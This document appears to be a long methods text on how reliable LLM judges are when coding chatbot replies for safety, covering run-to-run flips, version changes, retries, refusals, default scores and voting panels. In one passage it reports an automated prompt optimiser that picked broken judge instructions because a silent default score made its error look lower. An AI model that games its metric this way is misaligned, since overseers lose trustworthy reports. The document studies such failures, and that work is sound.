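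These drawbacks matter to a company that serves millions of users, but much less to a developer who wants to code 1,000 replies overnight. The developer can run an open model with the fix and let the job take longer. Someone who uses a commercial model through its provider can't install the fix and has to accept some variation.

Even with the fix, Zhao and colleagues guarantee matching results only if the chip, software version and number format stay the same. A research group that repeats the work on a newer machine may therefore get a few different verdicts from the same model.

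### How often verdicts flip at temperature zero

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much variation remains in commercial judges at temperature zero. Ayyagari, who works at Google, ran four judges ten times each on Google's cloud platform. The judges compared answers from ten models with those of an older model on prompts from the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 benchmarks. The answers stayed fixed, so only the judging could vary. After a pilot in which about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable, the main study also required verdicts in a set format.

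The flip rate here is the share of run pairs with different verdicts on a comparison, averaged over all comparisons. The last column shows how often two runs of the same judge produced different sets of top five models on Arena-Hard.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Top five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 53% |
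| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 38% |

Gemini, the main judge in the study, changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On these, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, so a developer who runs a judge like this only twice would miss about 60% of the unstable comparisons.

A low flip rate didn't guarantee a stable ranking. Gemini flipped far more often than Haiku, but its top three and top five never changed. Haiku's top five changed often because it rated the fifth- and sixth-place models almost equally, so a few flips could swap them. (The range in the table depends on how exact ties are broken.) Sonnet 4.5's top three also differed in 51–62% of pairs of runs. All four judges were consistent about which model was best and which models beat the older one overall.

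Suppose a developer releases a chatbot only when less than 5% of its replies are unsafe. A few flipped verdicts from the judge can also change the release decision if the true rate is close to 5%, but even many flips won't change it if the true rate is 1%.

Ayyagari describes the flip rate as a property of each judge as served on this platform, but it also seems to depend heavily on the task. In the pilot, which used 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Haiku's flip rate was about 2.9%, more than twenty times its rate in the main study. The pilot compared two models from the same family, which were probably harder to tell apart, and it used a different verdict format. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's flip rate from a published study applies to self-harm replies.

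The true rates may also be higher than those in the table. Ayyagari didn't prevent the platform from returning stored answers, which would make a judge look more consistent than it is. If this happened more often with Haiku, it could explain part of the difference between the judges. The study also can't show what caused the flips. Besides rounding, possible causes include differences between the provider's machines and the design of some large models, which send each token to only a few of their many components. In some systems, other users' requests can affect which components are used.

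Making the judge repeatable would remove only part of the uncertainty in a published figure. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, Ayyagari found that six of the nine pairs of neighboring models in the ranking were too close to separate statistically. Averaging out the differences between runs did not change that number, because the benchmark has only 500 prompts.

The same applies to the 1,000 replies about self-harm. If 30 verdicts flip independently of each other between two runs, the difference in the number of flagged replies has a standard deviation of about 5.5. If the developer instead collects a new sample of 1,000 replies from the same chatbot, whose true unsafe rate is 5%, the difference between the two samples has a standard deviation of about 9.7, even with a perfect judge.

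### How much lowering the temperature helps

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini decide which of two replies was better on 29 tasks, from coding to ethics. Each model judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature zero. The flip rate was lower at temperature zero, falling from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

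These figures aren't directly comparable with Ayyagari's because Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. If one of ten runs differs from the rest, the flip rate is 10%, but 20% of the pairs of runs disagree.

The random order of the replies probably inflates the flip rates. If the researcher records which model wrote the chosen reply, a judge that always chooses the reply shown first will seem to flip about half the time. If the researcher records the reply's position instead, a judge that always prefers the same reply will seem to flip whenever the order changes. The paper doesn't make clear which method was used, but either way its flip rates mix the effect of order with real inconsistency.

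This matters most for the flips that remained at temperature zero, which the paper attributes mainly to the provider's servers. On one task, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate at temperature zero was 50%, the rate we would expect if the order of the replies determined every verdict. A better test would keep the order fixed across reruns, as Ayyagari did, and measure the effect of order separately.

The smaller number of runs at temperature zero also makes the improvement look slightly larger than it is. If a verdict is equally likely to go either way, the measured flip rate averages about 44% over 50 runs but only 38% over ten, because small samples are more often lopsided by chance. This difference is far too small to explain the drop for GPT-4o-mini. Lowering the temperature almost certainly helped, but with only 29 tasks and two judges from one company, it is hard to predict how much other judges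 would benefit.

Both studies concern general quality, not safety, and Yagubyan chose pairs of good replies that were hard to tell apart. Most replies in safety coding are clearly safe, so the overall flip rate may well be lower than in these studies, but borderline replies are more like the close comparisons they used.

### A repeatable judge can be wrong every time

In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, by Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), four trained psychologists assessed each user's risk of suicide using 100 chat transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis helpline for young people. An open model, Mixtral-8x7B, answered the same 16 questions about each transcript, and its answers determined whether the risk was rated low, moderate, high or very high. The researchers repeated the model's assessment 30 times for each of three temperatures and three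 kinds of prompt.

When the prompt contained only the questions, without examples, the model's repeated ratings at temperature zero agreed perfectly on which users were at high risk and which were at very high risk (alpha = 1.00). The psychologists agreed with each other much less (alphas of 0.63 and 0.76). But the model identified only 5% of the users whom the psychologists had placed at high risk and 6% of those at very high risk, so consistency alone would have been a poor basis for choosing between the model and the psychologists.

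The model's perfect consistency on very high risk is less impressive given that it hardly ever used that category. It also agreed with itself perfectly at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, and its sensitivity stayed at 6%. When the prompt included examples, increasing the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the model's agreement with itself on high risk from 0.96 to 0.49, but raised its sensitivity, based on a majority vote over the 30 runs, from 48% to 62%. With so few cases, the rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, but the loss of consistency didn't make the model much worse.

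Mixtral is an old model, and the program showed it only selected excerpts from each conversation, so missing text may explain some of the misses. The low sensitivity is therefore weak evidence about current judges. The task also differed slightly from safety coding, since the model assessed the users rather than a chatbot's replies. Even with these limits, the result shows that a judge can give the same answers on every run and still be useless.

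Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same pattern with two small open judges that scored each of 300 replies three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the replies, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores of nine people, who agreed with each other almost perfectly. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. Stronger judges can have the same weakness, like the repeatable but position-biased ones in *Reliability without Validity*.

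### What a fixed setting hides

Variation between runs can be useful because it shows which verdicts the judge is unsure about. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) had models answer the same multiple-choice questions ten times at different temperatures. They called an answer consistent if the model gave it at least nine times. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-instruct.

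| Temperature | Average accuracy | Consistent answers | Consistent but wrong | Share of consistent answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 22% | 73% |
| 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 7% | 86% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 made the model much more consistent but hardly more accurate. Many answers that had varied became consistently wrong. Consistency was therefore a better sign of a correct answer at a temperature of 1, where answers were more likely to vary.

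Raising the temperature to expose errors worked much less well for larger models. Llama-3.3-70B was consistently wrong on 18% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 16% at a temperature of 1. A higher temperature shows which questions a model is unsure about, but not which ones it gets confidently wrong. A strong judge that has misunderstood the codebook will probably make the same error at any reasonable temperature.

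Temperature zero can also distort the unsafe rate that a developer reports. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 replies are borderline, and the judge gives each a 45% probability of being unsafe. At temperature zero it marks all 40 safe, but at temperature 1 it flags about 18 of them, which raises the unsafe rate by 1.8 percentage points.

If the judge's probabilities are accurate, 18 of the 40 replies are unsafe. At temperature zero, the judge misses all 18, so its overall rate is wrong. But it makes slightly fewer mistakes on individual replies, 18 compared with about 20 at a temperature of 1, where it misses some unsafe replies and flags some safe ones. The better setting depends on whether the developer wants an accurate percentage of unsafe replies or fewer mistakes on individual replies.

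A judge's probabilities may be far from accurate, so raising the temperature won't necessarily give a better percentage. Identical results across reruns at temperature zero aren't good evidence that a verdict is certain. The same is true at higher temperatures if the seed is fixed, because every run repeats the same draw. Judging a sample of replies several times at a higher temperature, with a different seed each time, gives a better idea of how many verdicts are close calls.

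### When the judge's model changes

Providers often offer a model under both a general name, or alias, and a dated version name. They can point the alias to a newer version at any time, so a developer who wants a fixed judge should use the dated name if one exists. Ayyagari used aliases and checked the version the platform reported, which stayed the same throughout the study. This check is useful, but it misses hardware or software changes that the provider makes without changing the reported version.

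Moving to a new version of the judge model can change the results considerably. On MT-Bench, where judges score single answers from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average score of 8.33, while Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers an average of 7.64. On Arena-Hard, the two judges ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite order. Neither result shows that one version is better. But if a safety developer counted every reply below a fixed score as unsafe, a drop like the one on MT-Bench could sharply raise the reported unsafe rate even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

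A dated version can also become unavailable. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. Once a provider retires a judge, researchers can't rerun it to check a published figure or use it on a new chatbot.

The developer should therefore save the original replies and have the new judge code them again. Suppose the old judge flagged 50 of 1,000 replies from last year's chatbot, and the new judge flags 35 of 1,000 from this year's. If the new judge flags only 36 of last year's replies, almost all of the drop comes from the change of judge rather than from safer replies. The developer can make this comparison with the saved replies even after the old judge is gone. While both judges are available, the developer can also run them on the same replies, and a person can read the ones where the verdicts differ and decide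 which judge applied the codebook better.

A new judge may not support the settings used for the old one. Ayyagari could run all four judges at temperature zero, but some commercial reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, allow only one temperature, and not every provider offers a seed. Some reasoning models instead let the developer limit how much they reason. Ayyagari set this limit to the minimum for Gemini to save money, and acknowledges that a higher limit could have made Gemini's verdicts more or less stable.

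Developers who need the same judge for years can download an open model and keep a copy. They can also control its settings and install software that makes its results exactly repeatable. Thomas and colleagues ran Mixtral on a single graphics chip, so this needn't be expensive. However, the best open models are some months behind the best commercial ones, and a model small enough to fit on one chip may be much weaker. A commercial judge that catches 85% of unsafe replies but gives inconsistent verdicts on a few is more useful than a fully consistent open one that catches only half.

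Whichever judge they use, developers should save every prompt and answer, along with the date, the exact model version, the provider and all the settings. Other researchers can then recalculate the published percentage from the saved verdicts and have people check any of them, even if no one can run the judge again.

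## Handling failed, unreadable and refused judgments

Even with fixed settings, some calls to the judge return no usable verdict because the connection failed, the answer was unreadable or the judge refused. The program may then retry the call. Someone may also rerun a judgment because they doubt the verdict. A retry is harmless if the reason for it is unrelated to which verdict the judge would give, as is usually the case with a dropped connection. Rerunning a judgment because the verdict looks wrong is never harmless in this sense, since the developer then replaces or keeps verdicts according to what they are. Unreadable answers and refusals may or may not be related to the verdict, and a program may retry them thousands of times without anyone checking.

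### Failed connections

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, had GPT-4o judge 12,000 chatbot replies to users who described a serious illness and said they would treat it themselves. When a call failed for a technical reason, the program waited and sent the same input again, up to a limit of eight attempts. It never repeated a judgment that GPT-4o had completed. All 12,000 replies got a verdict.

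The program retried only when it had no verdict, so these retries couldn't select among verdicts. But technical failures can affect some chatbots more than others, and all 21 extra attempts were for replies by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its replies were the longest, with a median of 577 words compared with about 300 for the next longest, and it gave unsafe guidance in 97% of its conversations, more than any other chatbot. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, which could be due to one brief outage. If the program had dropped failed calls instead of retrying them, all the lost verdicts would have been on Gemini's replies.

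A job can also stop partway through. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran out of credit while two judges were choosing the better of two answers. The judges had finished only 44 and 170 of the 260 comparisons, so the researchers didn't report how much rewording the instructions changed these judges' verdicts. A partial result can be badly misleading if the file is sorted, for example with the riskiest messages last.

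### Unreadable answers

Some answers are unreadable because the judge buries its verdict in an explanation or reaches the length limit before stating one. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave all 25 of their judges a generous limit of 1,024 tokens, because a judge that begins with a preamble can use up a tight limit and leave only a fragment. Other unreadable answers are informative, as when a few judges returned "UNCLEAR" although the instructions allowed only fixed labels. Repeating the query until the judge answers "safe" or "unsafe" discards this information.

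Before asking the judge again, the developer should try to fix the parser, the part of the program that finds the verdict in the judge's answer. If the program saved the answers, a corrected parser can reread them all at no cost and without replacing any old judgment with a new one.

Asking again until the answer is readable can distort the result if one verdict is harder to read than the other. This could easily happen in safety coding, since a judge may explain an unsafe verdict at length but answer "safe" in one word. Suppose a judge leans unsafe on a borderline reply 60% of the time. Its answer is readable 70% of the time when it leans unsafe and 95% of the time when it leans safe. On each attempt, the program gets a readable unsafe verdict with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% and a readable safe one with probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 38%. The other 20% of attempts lead to another try with the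 same odds. The program therefore ends up recording "unsafe" with probability:

0.42 / (0.42 + 0.38) = 52.5%

Over many such replies, dropping the unreadable answers would also give 52.5%, but the developer would see that 20% of the verdicts were missing. Retrying distorts the result in the same way but leaves no verdicts missing.

Retrying does help when the judge's verdict on each reply is fixed and only the format varies. Suppose the judge considers 600 of 1,000 replies unsafe on every run and the other 400 safe on every run, with the same chances of a readable answer (70% for unsafe verdicts and 95% for safe ones). After one attempt, the program can expect 420 unsafe verdicts, 380 safe ones and 200 unreadable answers. It would expect the same counts from 1,000 borderline replies, but retrying has a different effect when the verdicts are fixed.

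| How the judge behaves | Unsafe rate if the program drops unreadable answers | Unsafe rate if it retries until readable |
|---|---|---|
| Leans unsafe 60% of the time on every reply | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Always considers the same 600 of 1,000 replies unsafe | 52.5% | 60% |

To find out which situation is closer to the truth, the developer can rerun a sample of the replies whose verdicts were readable the first time. If hardly any verdicts change, retrying the unreadable ones is probably safe.

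The number of verdicts still missing after each attempt helps show whether failures are random or tied to particular replies. Suppose a judge assesses 1,000 replies and 24% of attempts fail, as in Ayyagari's pilot study. If the failures are independent, each retry leaves about 24% of the remaining verdicts missing, so the number missing falls from 240 after the first attempt to 58 after the second and 14 after the third. A fall like this would suggest random failures. If the same 240 replies fail every time, three attempts recover none of their verdicts and take 48% more calls than one attempt. If the number hardly falls, something about those replies is probably making the judge's answers unreadable.

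Weng and colleagues allowed up to two retries, but 21% of Gemini 3 Flash's judgments under reworded policies (153 of 735) were still unreadable. If attempts failed independently, about 59% of them would have to fail to produce that result. It seems more likely that certain prompts kept producing unreadable answers.

Batching can also lose verdicts. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent items to judges in batches of 50, one batch came back eight verdicts short. They rejected it and ran it again, because matching verdicts to items by position would have misaligned every verdict after the gap. Requiring the judge to repeat each item's ID next to its verdict makes such gaps easy to detect.

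### Identical and reworded retries

If a judge is deterministic, sending the same prompt again produces the same text, so an unreadable answer stays unreadable. An identical retry can help only if something varies between runs, such as the random sampling at a higher temperature or the arithmetic on a provider's servers. Raising the temperature only for retries isn't a good solution, because the developer would be judging the replies that caused trouble under different settings from the rest.

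Rewording the prompt is more likely than repeating it to produce a readable answer, but it changes the measurement. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave judges 880 items, each in two equivalent wordings, and also repeated the same wordings. Verdicts on whether a statement was accurate agreed 5.7 percentage points less often across wordings than across identical repeats. For ratings of a text's coherence from 1 to 5, the gap was 18.1 points, although more than half of it disappeared when the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low". These figures are averages over the judges that were fairly consistent on identical repeats, and neither task was safety coding.

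An effect of 5.7 points would change only three or four verdicts if the developer used a reworded prompt for 60 of the 1,000 replies. The damage could be greater if the new wording pushes the judge in one direction, for example by adding "if in doubt, answer SAFE". When the original wording fails often, the developer would do better to correct it and judge all 1,000 replies again.

Using a different model for the failed items has the same drawback, since two judges can apply the same codebook quite differently. It may still be better than having no verdict, as long as the developer reports those items separately.

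### Enforced output formats

Preventing unreadable answers is better than retrying them, and a small change to the prompt is sometimes enough. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers on one task were unreadable with one set of prompt wordings and 12% with the other. They think this is partly because some wordings asked for "A or B" without insisting on a single-word answer.

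Many providers also let the developer enforce a format, so that the judge can return only certain fields and labels. Jamil and Schmitt did this and had no unreadable verdicts. Weng and colleagues asked for a format only in the prompt, because providers don't all support enforcement equally well, and they lost a fifth of one judge's verdicts. The two studies used different judges and tasks, so enforcement may not explain the whole gap.

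One common way to enforce a format is to block every token that would break it. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 20% to UNSAFE, 10% to SAFE and 70% to words that would begin an explanation or a refusal. Blocking those words raises the probabilities to 67% for UNSAFE and 33% for SAFE. The answer is now always readable, but it does not show that the judge would probably have written something else. Adding a label such as CANNOT JUDGE reveals some of these cases, and the developer can count them as missing. An enforced format also may not prevent refusals from a provider's separate safety filter.

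The order of the fields can matter too. If the verdict comes first, the judge writes it before any reasoning, and the explanation can only justify it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, put the explanation before the score in a judge of code quality, without changing the scoring rules. Exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. This is weak evidence, since the gain was five more matches among 54 software projects, an earlier version of the prompt had already reached 46.3%, and a model had produced most of the reference scores. But changing the order takes almost no effort.

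### When the judge refuses

An LLM judge will sometimes refuse to score material about self-harm, and the program that called it may not detect the refusal. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used Claude to score chatbots in Portuguese on a benchmark with six safety items. Claude refused to score two of the six, whatever the chatbot had replied. The refusals came back as normal responses with a special stop-reason code, so a program that checked only for errors would have missed them. The project's software averaged the remaining four scores, and eight of its past reports gave the average without mentioning that two items were missing.

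On the four scored items, the team's own model averaged 9.00 out of 10 and a rival averaged 9.75. Each model's two missing scores could have been anything from 1 to 10, so the team's model could have averaged between 6.3 and 9.3 over all six items, and the rival between 6.8 and 9.8. The benchmark results therefore don't show which did better. The comparison was at least even-handed, because Claude refused to score the same two items for every chatbot. But it left out the prompts that Claude's safety filter treated as most sensitive, which are presumably among the most important to test. Menezes and colleagues have since corrected the reports to show how many items were scored and how many were refused.

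Refusal rates can also differ greatly between judges that see identical prompts. In one of the *JudgeSense* tasks, judges decided which of two passages about COVID-19 was more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 249 of 1,000 calls, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet's other calls produced 583 verdicts and 168 unreadable answers. Counting its refusals as unreadable would put its rate of format errors at 41.7%. The correct rate, among calls that it didn't refuse, is 22.4%.

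Rewording the prompt probably wouldn't have recovered many of Sonnet's verdicts. The published counts imply that it refused to judge 119 pairs of passages under both wordings and 11 under only one. Those 11 are still a problem for researchers studying the effect of wording, because if they analyze only the pairs that the judge answered, the wording has influenced which pairs they include.

Providers use different codes for refusals. Bellibatlu and colleagues list "refusal" for Anthropic, "content_filter" for services that follow OpenAI's format, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" for Google. A program that recognizes only one of these will report no refusals for the other providers' judges.

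Refusals damage safety coding most when they depend on the content of the chatbot's reply. Suppose the judge refuses to code 30 of the 50 unsafe replies in the running example because they describe methods of self-harm, and judges everything else correctly. It then flags 20 of the 970 replies it coded. If the refused replies are excluded, the reported unsafe rate is 2.1% instead of 5%, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

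### Default values

Programs often replace a missing score with a default value, sometimes only because a programmer wanted to stop the program from crashing. In a case Wahi describes, a judge rated software projects from 1 to 5, and an automated system repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced all the scoring rules with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any of the required scores, and the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the system selected the broken instructions as the best. A person discovered the problem during an audit.

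A constant score can have a lower average error than a real judge because the middle of the scale is never very far from the right answer. If people rate four projects 2, 3, 3 and 4, a constant 3 is off by half a point on average. A judge that gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5 puts them in the right order but is off by one point each time.

If 95% of the replies are safe, a program that defaults to "safe" whenever the judge's answer is unreadable will usually be right, and its agreement with human coders may even go up. If the judge never returns a readable answer, the program will label every reply safe. Defaulting to "unsafe" is better for a filter that decides what users see, because an error then blocks a harmless reply instead of releasing a harmful one. In a published percentage, however, that default just produces an error in the other direction.

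Defaults can also be inconsistent within one study. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether AI agents in simulated companies would carry out requests they shouldn't. Programs checked for harm, and an LLM judge decided only whether the agent had noticed the risk. The judge needed more than one call for 29 runs and returned no usable verdict for nine. In the six of those nine that involved improper requests, the researchers counted the agent as having noticed the risk only if it had asked the user for verification. But when the provider's filter blocked the agent itself, they skipped the judge and counted the agent as having noticed the risk.

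Only nine of more than 13,000 runs lack a verdict, so these choices hardly affect the results. If a judge refused a quarter of the time, the defaults would determine thousands of labels. Three of the nine runs were classed as harmful under a later version of the harm checks, and Zhao and Lin warn against treating a missing verdict as a finding that the agent noticed nothing.

### Rechecking unwelcome verdicts

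Double-checking only the unsafe verdicts can let more unsafe replies go unflagged. Developers may do it because these verdicts are rare and each one counts against the chatbot. Suppose the judge flags a particular unsafe reply on 80% of runs, and the developer keeps an unsafe verdict only if a second run agrees. If the runs are independent, the chance that the reply is flagged falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Requiring a third run to agree as well would reduce it to 51%.

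The rule can turn an overestimate into an underestimate when applied to the 1,000 replies. The earlier judge that raises many false alarms reports an unsafe rate of 7.8% instead of 5%. If it independently flags 80% of unsafe replies and 4% of safe ones on each run, about 32 unsafe replies and one or two safe ones remain flagged after the recheck, and the rate falls to 3.4%. If the judge made the same errors on every run, the recheck would leave the rate at 7.8%.

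This rule can be useful for making a short list for clinicians to read, because almost everything on it will be unsafe. A published rate is misleading if the developer doesn't mention that the rule was used, especially if the developer introduced it after seeing a high number or applied it to only one of two chatbots. Rechecking only the safe verdicts, and flagging a reply if either run flags it, has the opposite effect and raises the 80% to 96%. To measure how often verdicts flip, the developer should rerun randomly chosen replies, whatever their first verdict.

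### Reporting a range

When verdicts are still missing after the retries, the developer can report the range of possible unsafe rates instead of guessing. Suppose a weaker chatbot answers the same 1,000 messages, and the judge returns 940 verdicts, of which 188 are unsafe. The unsafe rate among the coded replies is 188/940, or 20%. If all 60 missing replies are safe, the overall rate is 188/1,000, or 18.8%. If they are all unsafe, it is 248/1,000, or 24.8%.

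The range is as wide as the share of missing verdicts, here 6 percentage points. Collecting more replies doesn't narrow it if the judge keeps failing at the same rate. The range is a much bigger problem when unsafe replies are rare. If the judge had flagged 47 of the 940 replies, the rate among coded replies would be 5%, but the overall rate could be anywhere from 4.7% to 10.7%. These ranges also treat every verdict the judge returned as correct.

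People can narrow the range by coding the missing replies themselves. At the pace of the doctors in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, one person could rate 60 replies in under an hour and a half. Coding a random sample would also help. If a clinician codes 20 of the 60 and finds ten unsafe, the best estimate is that about 30 of the 60 are unsafe, for an overall rate of 21.8%.

Weng and colleagues published a range of this kind for the excess flip rate, not the unsafe rate. Gemini 3 Flash's excess flip rate was 7.6% across the 582 comparisons with readable verdicts. Counting the 153 unreadable cases as flips raises it to 26.6%. The 7.6% figure leaves out the missing cases, as the 20% in the example above does, so it isn't the lowest possible value. Counting them all as unchanged would give about 5.8%. The range also excludes 55 of the 300 items because their reruns on the original policy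 were unreadable.

A wide range can be enough to answer a question. The other judges in that study had excess flip rates of 3.6% or less, so on these figures Gemini was the least stable however the missing cases would have turned out. For the COVID-19 passages, Bellibatlu and colleagues could say only that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict under both wordings in 48.6% to 74.6% of cases. That range is too wide to be much use, but a single figure would have depended on a guess about the 130 pairs with at least one refusal.

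### A retry policy and its log

The developer should write the retry policy before the run and apply it to every chatbot. A reasonable one might look like this.

| What happened | What the program does | What it records if this fails |
|---|---|---|
| The connection failed | Sends the identical request again, up to eight attempts in all, with longer waits each time | Missing: technical failure |
| The answer is unreadable | Rereads the saved text with a corrected parser, then makes at most two identical retries and keeps the first readable verdict | Missing: unreadable |
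| The judge refused | Makes one identical retry, then sends the reply to a person | Missing: refused |
| Someone doubts the verdict | Keeps the verdict and adds a note for human review | Not applicable |

If the judge is fully deterministic, the program should skip the retries for unreadable answers and refusals. The developer should decide in advance how many missing verdicts are acceptable. If a difference of 2 percentage points between two chatbots would affect a release, 6% missing is too many, and the developer should fix the prompt and judge everything again.

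Researchers should count missing items separately for each chatbot. Zhao and Lin excluded 174 runs in which an agent had asked the user to verify something and the test had no reply prepared. GPT 6 Luna accounted for 67 of these and Claude Opus 5.5 for only one. Excluding them is defensible because the missing replies were a flaw in the test, but counting them as failures would lower GPT 6 Luna's completion rate on legitimate tasks from 76.7% to 67.6%. The paper gives the results both ways.

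The log needs one entry for every attempt, including failed ones. Each entry should contain the item's ID, the attempt number, the time, the full prompt, the model version and settings, the judge's unedited answer, the provider's code for why the answer stopped, the parsed verdict, and the reason for any retry. Human labels for items without a judge verdict belong in a separate column, so that nobody mistakes them for the judge's. Other researchers can then recalculate the unsafe rate from the first attempts alone and see how much the retries changed it.

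## Repeating judgments and combining several judges

A developer can run the same judge several times on every reply, or give each reply to several models, and then combine the verdicts. Repeating one judge evens out its inconsistency but leaves its systematic errors in place. Combining different models can remove some systematic errors, but fewer than you might expect from the number of judges, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

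### What a majority vote does

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on a reply 80% of the time, independently on each run. In three runs, it is right all three times with probability 0.8³ = 51.2% and exactly twice with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority verdict from three runs is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and the majority verdict from five runs is right 94.2% of the time.

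Now suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict on another reply 80% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a majority of five verdicts is wrong 94.2% of the time, yet the votes look just as convincing as before.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show how much voting across repeated judgments will help. Voting helps a lot if an 80% accurate judge has an 80% chance of being right on each reply, but it does nothing if the judge is always right on 800 of 1,000 replies and always wrong on the other 200.

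In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran judges repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 on a benchmark of 419 tricky pairs of answers and measured the correlation between their errors on different runs. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the judge makes the same errors every time. The correlation was 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

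The middle column of the table applies their formula to a judge with 80% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.7.

| Votes per reply | Right 80% of the time on every reply | 80% accurate overall, error correlation 0.7 | Leans the wrong way on this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.5% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.7% | 5.8% |

Repetition helps some judges. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of judges' inconsistency, found that the majority vote of three runs agreed with human judgments more often than a single run did on average. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the majority vote even beat the best single run. Majority voting helps only at a temperature above zero.

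### How many repeats a stable verdict takes

Yagubyan also estimated how many runs a developer needs for a stable majority. He drew smaller sets from each judge's 50 verdicts on a pair of replies and checked how often the majority in a set matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time. On average, it took three runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%.

Most of the extra runs go to a minority of difficult items. For the 14 pairs with low flip rates, three runs were enough for 95%. For the 15 pairs with flip rates of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 runs didn't reach 95%. The paper's abstract gives 15 runs as enough for 95% on unstable pairs, but its detailed results contradict this. Some of these pairs may have no stable majority. If a judge is equally likely to choose either reply, its majority over 50 runs is partly luck, and another 50 runs could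 easily favor the other reply.

Yagubyan's curve can show a developer how many times to repeat a judgment to get the judge's own majority verdict, but that verdict may be wrong. The Mixtral judge that consistently missed nearly all the young people at very high risk of suicide would have reached its majority verdict with a single run.

Most verdicts on the 1,000 replies about self-harm never change, so it makes more sense to judge each reply three times and add runs only where the verdicts differ than to judge every reply 11 times. The rule for adding runs must be the same for safe and unsafe verdicts, or it will shift the unsafe rate just as selective rechecking does. Voting over reordered batches also reduces flips, but slowly.

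### Panels of different models

A different judge might not share the errors that one judge repeats from run to run. The argument for a panel is that companies train their models differently, so when one model makes an error, two others that don't make it will often outvote it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges on six datasets.

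Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested juries of LLM judges on safety. They formed one jury from the larger model in each of five families, another from the smaller models, and a third from three judges chosen partly because their biases should cancel out. Each jury decided by majority vote. In every harm category, the juries' agreement with people was higher than the best single judge's or close to it. Juries are therefore useful to a developer who has no human labels and so doesn't know which single judge is best.

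The hand-picked jury was also the least sensitive to irrelevant features, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected its verdicts. In the tie test, Llama 3 70B favored replies with an added apology by 66 points and Claude 3 Sonnet by 46, while Command R Plus was almost neutral. The first two can outvote the third, which may explain the effect of apologies. Nine of the 11 judges in the study favored apologies, so most panels would have the same problem. The researchers chose the jury using results on the same replies, so it may do less well on new ones.

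Other comparisons are mixed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found that a majority vote of three models caught more violations and raised fewer false alarms than single models. But *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that a majority vote of five models agreed slightly less with crowd workers on harmful posts about US elections. Keeman and Keeman cite a study of chatbot safety for users with psychosis in which the best single judge had a kappa of 0.75 and the jury 0.74.

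### How far models share errors

Kohli had nine models from seven companies label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the most common human label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such pairs would have been less than one.

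A formula from survey statistics converts such overlap into a number of independent votes. With *n* judges and an average correlation *r* between their errors, the panel is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average correlation between Kohli's nine judges was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even a very large panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

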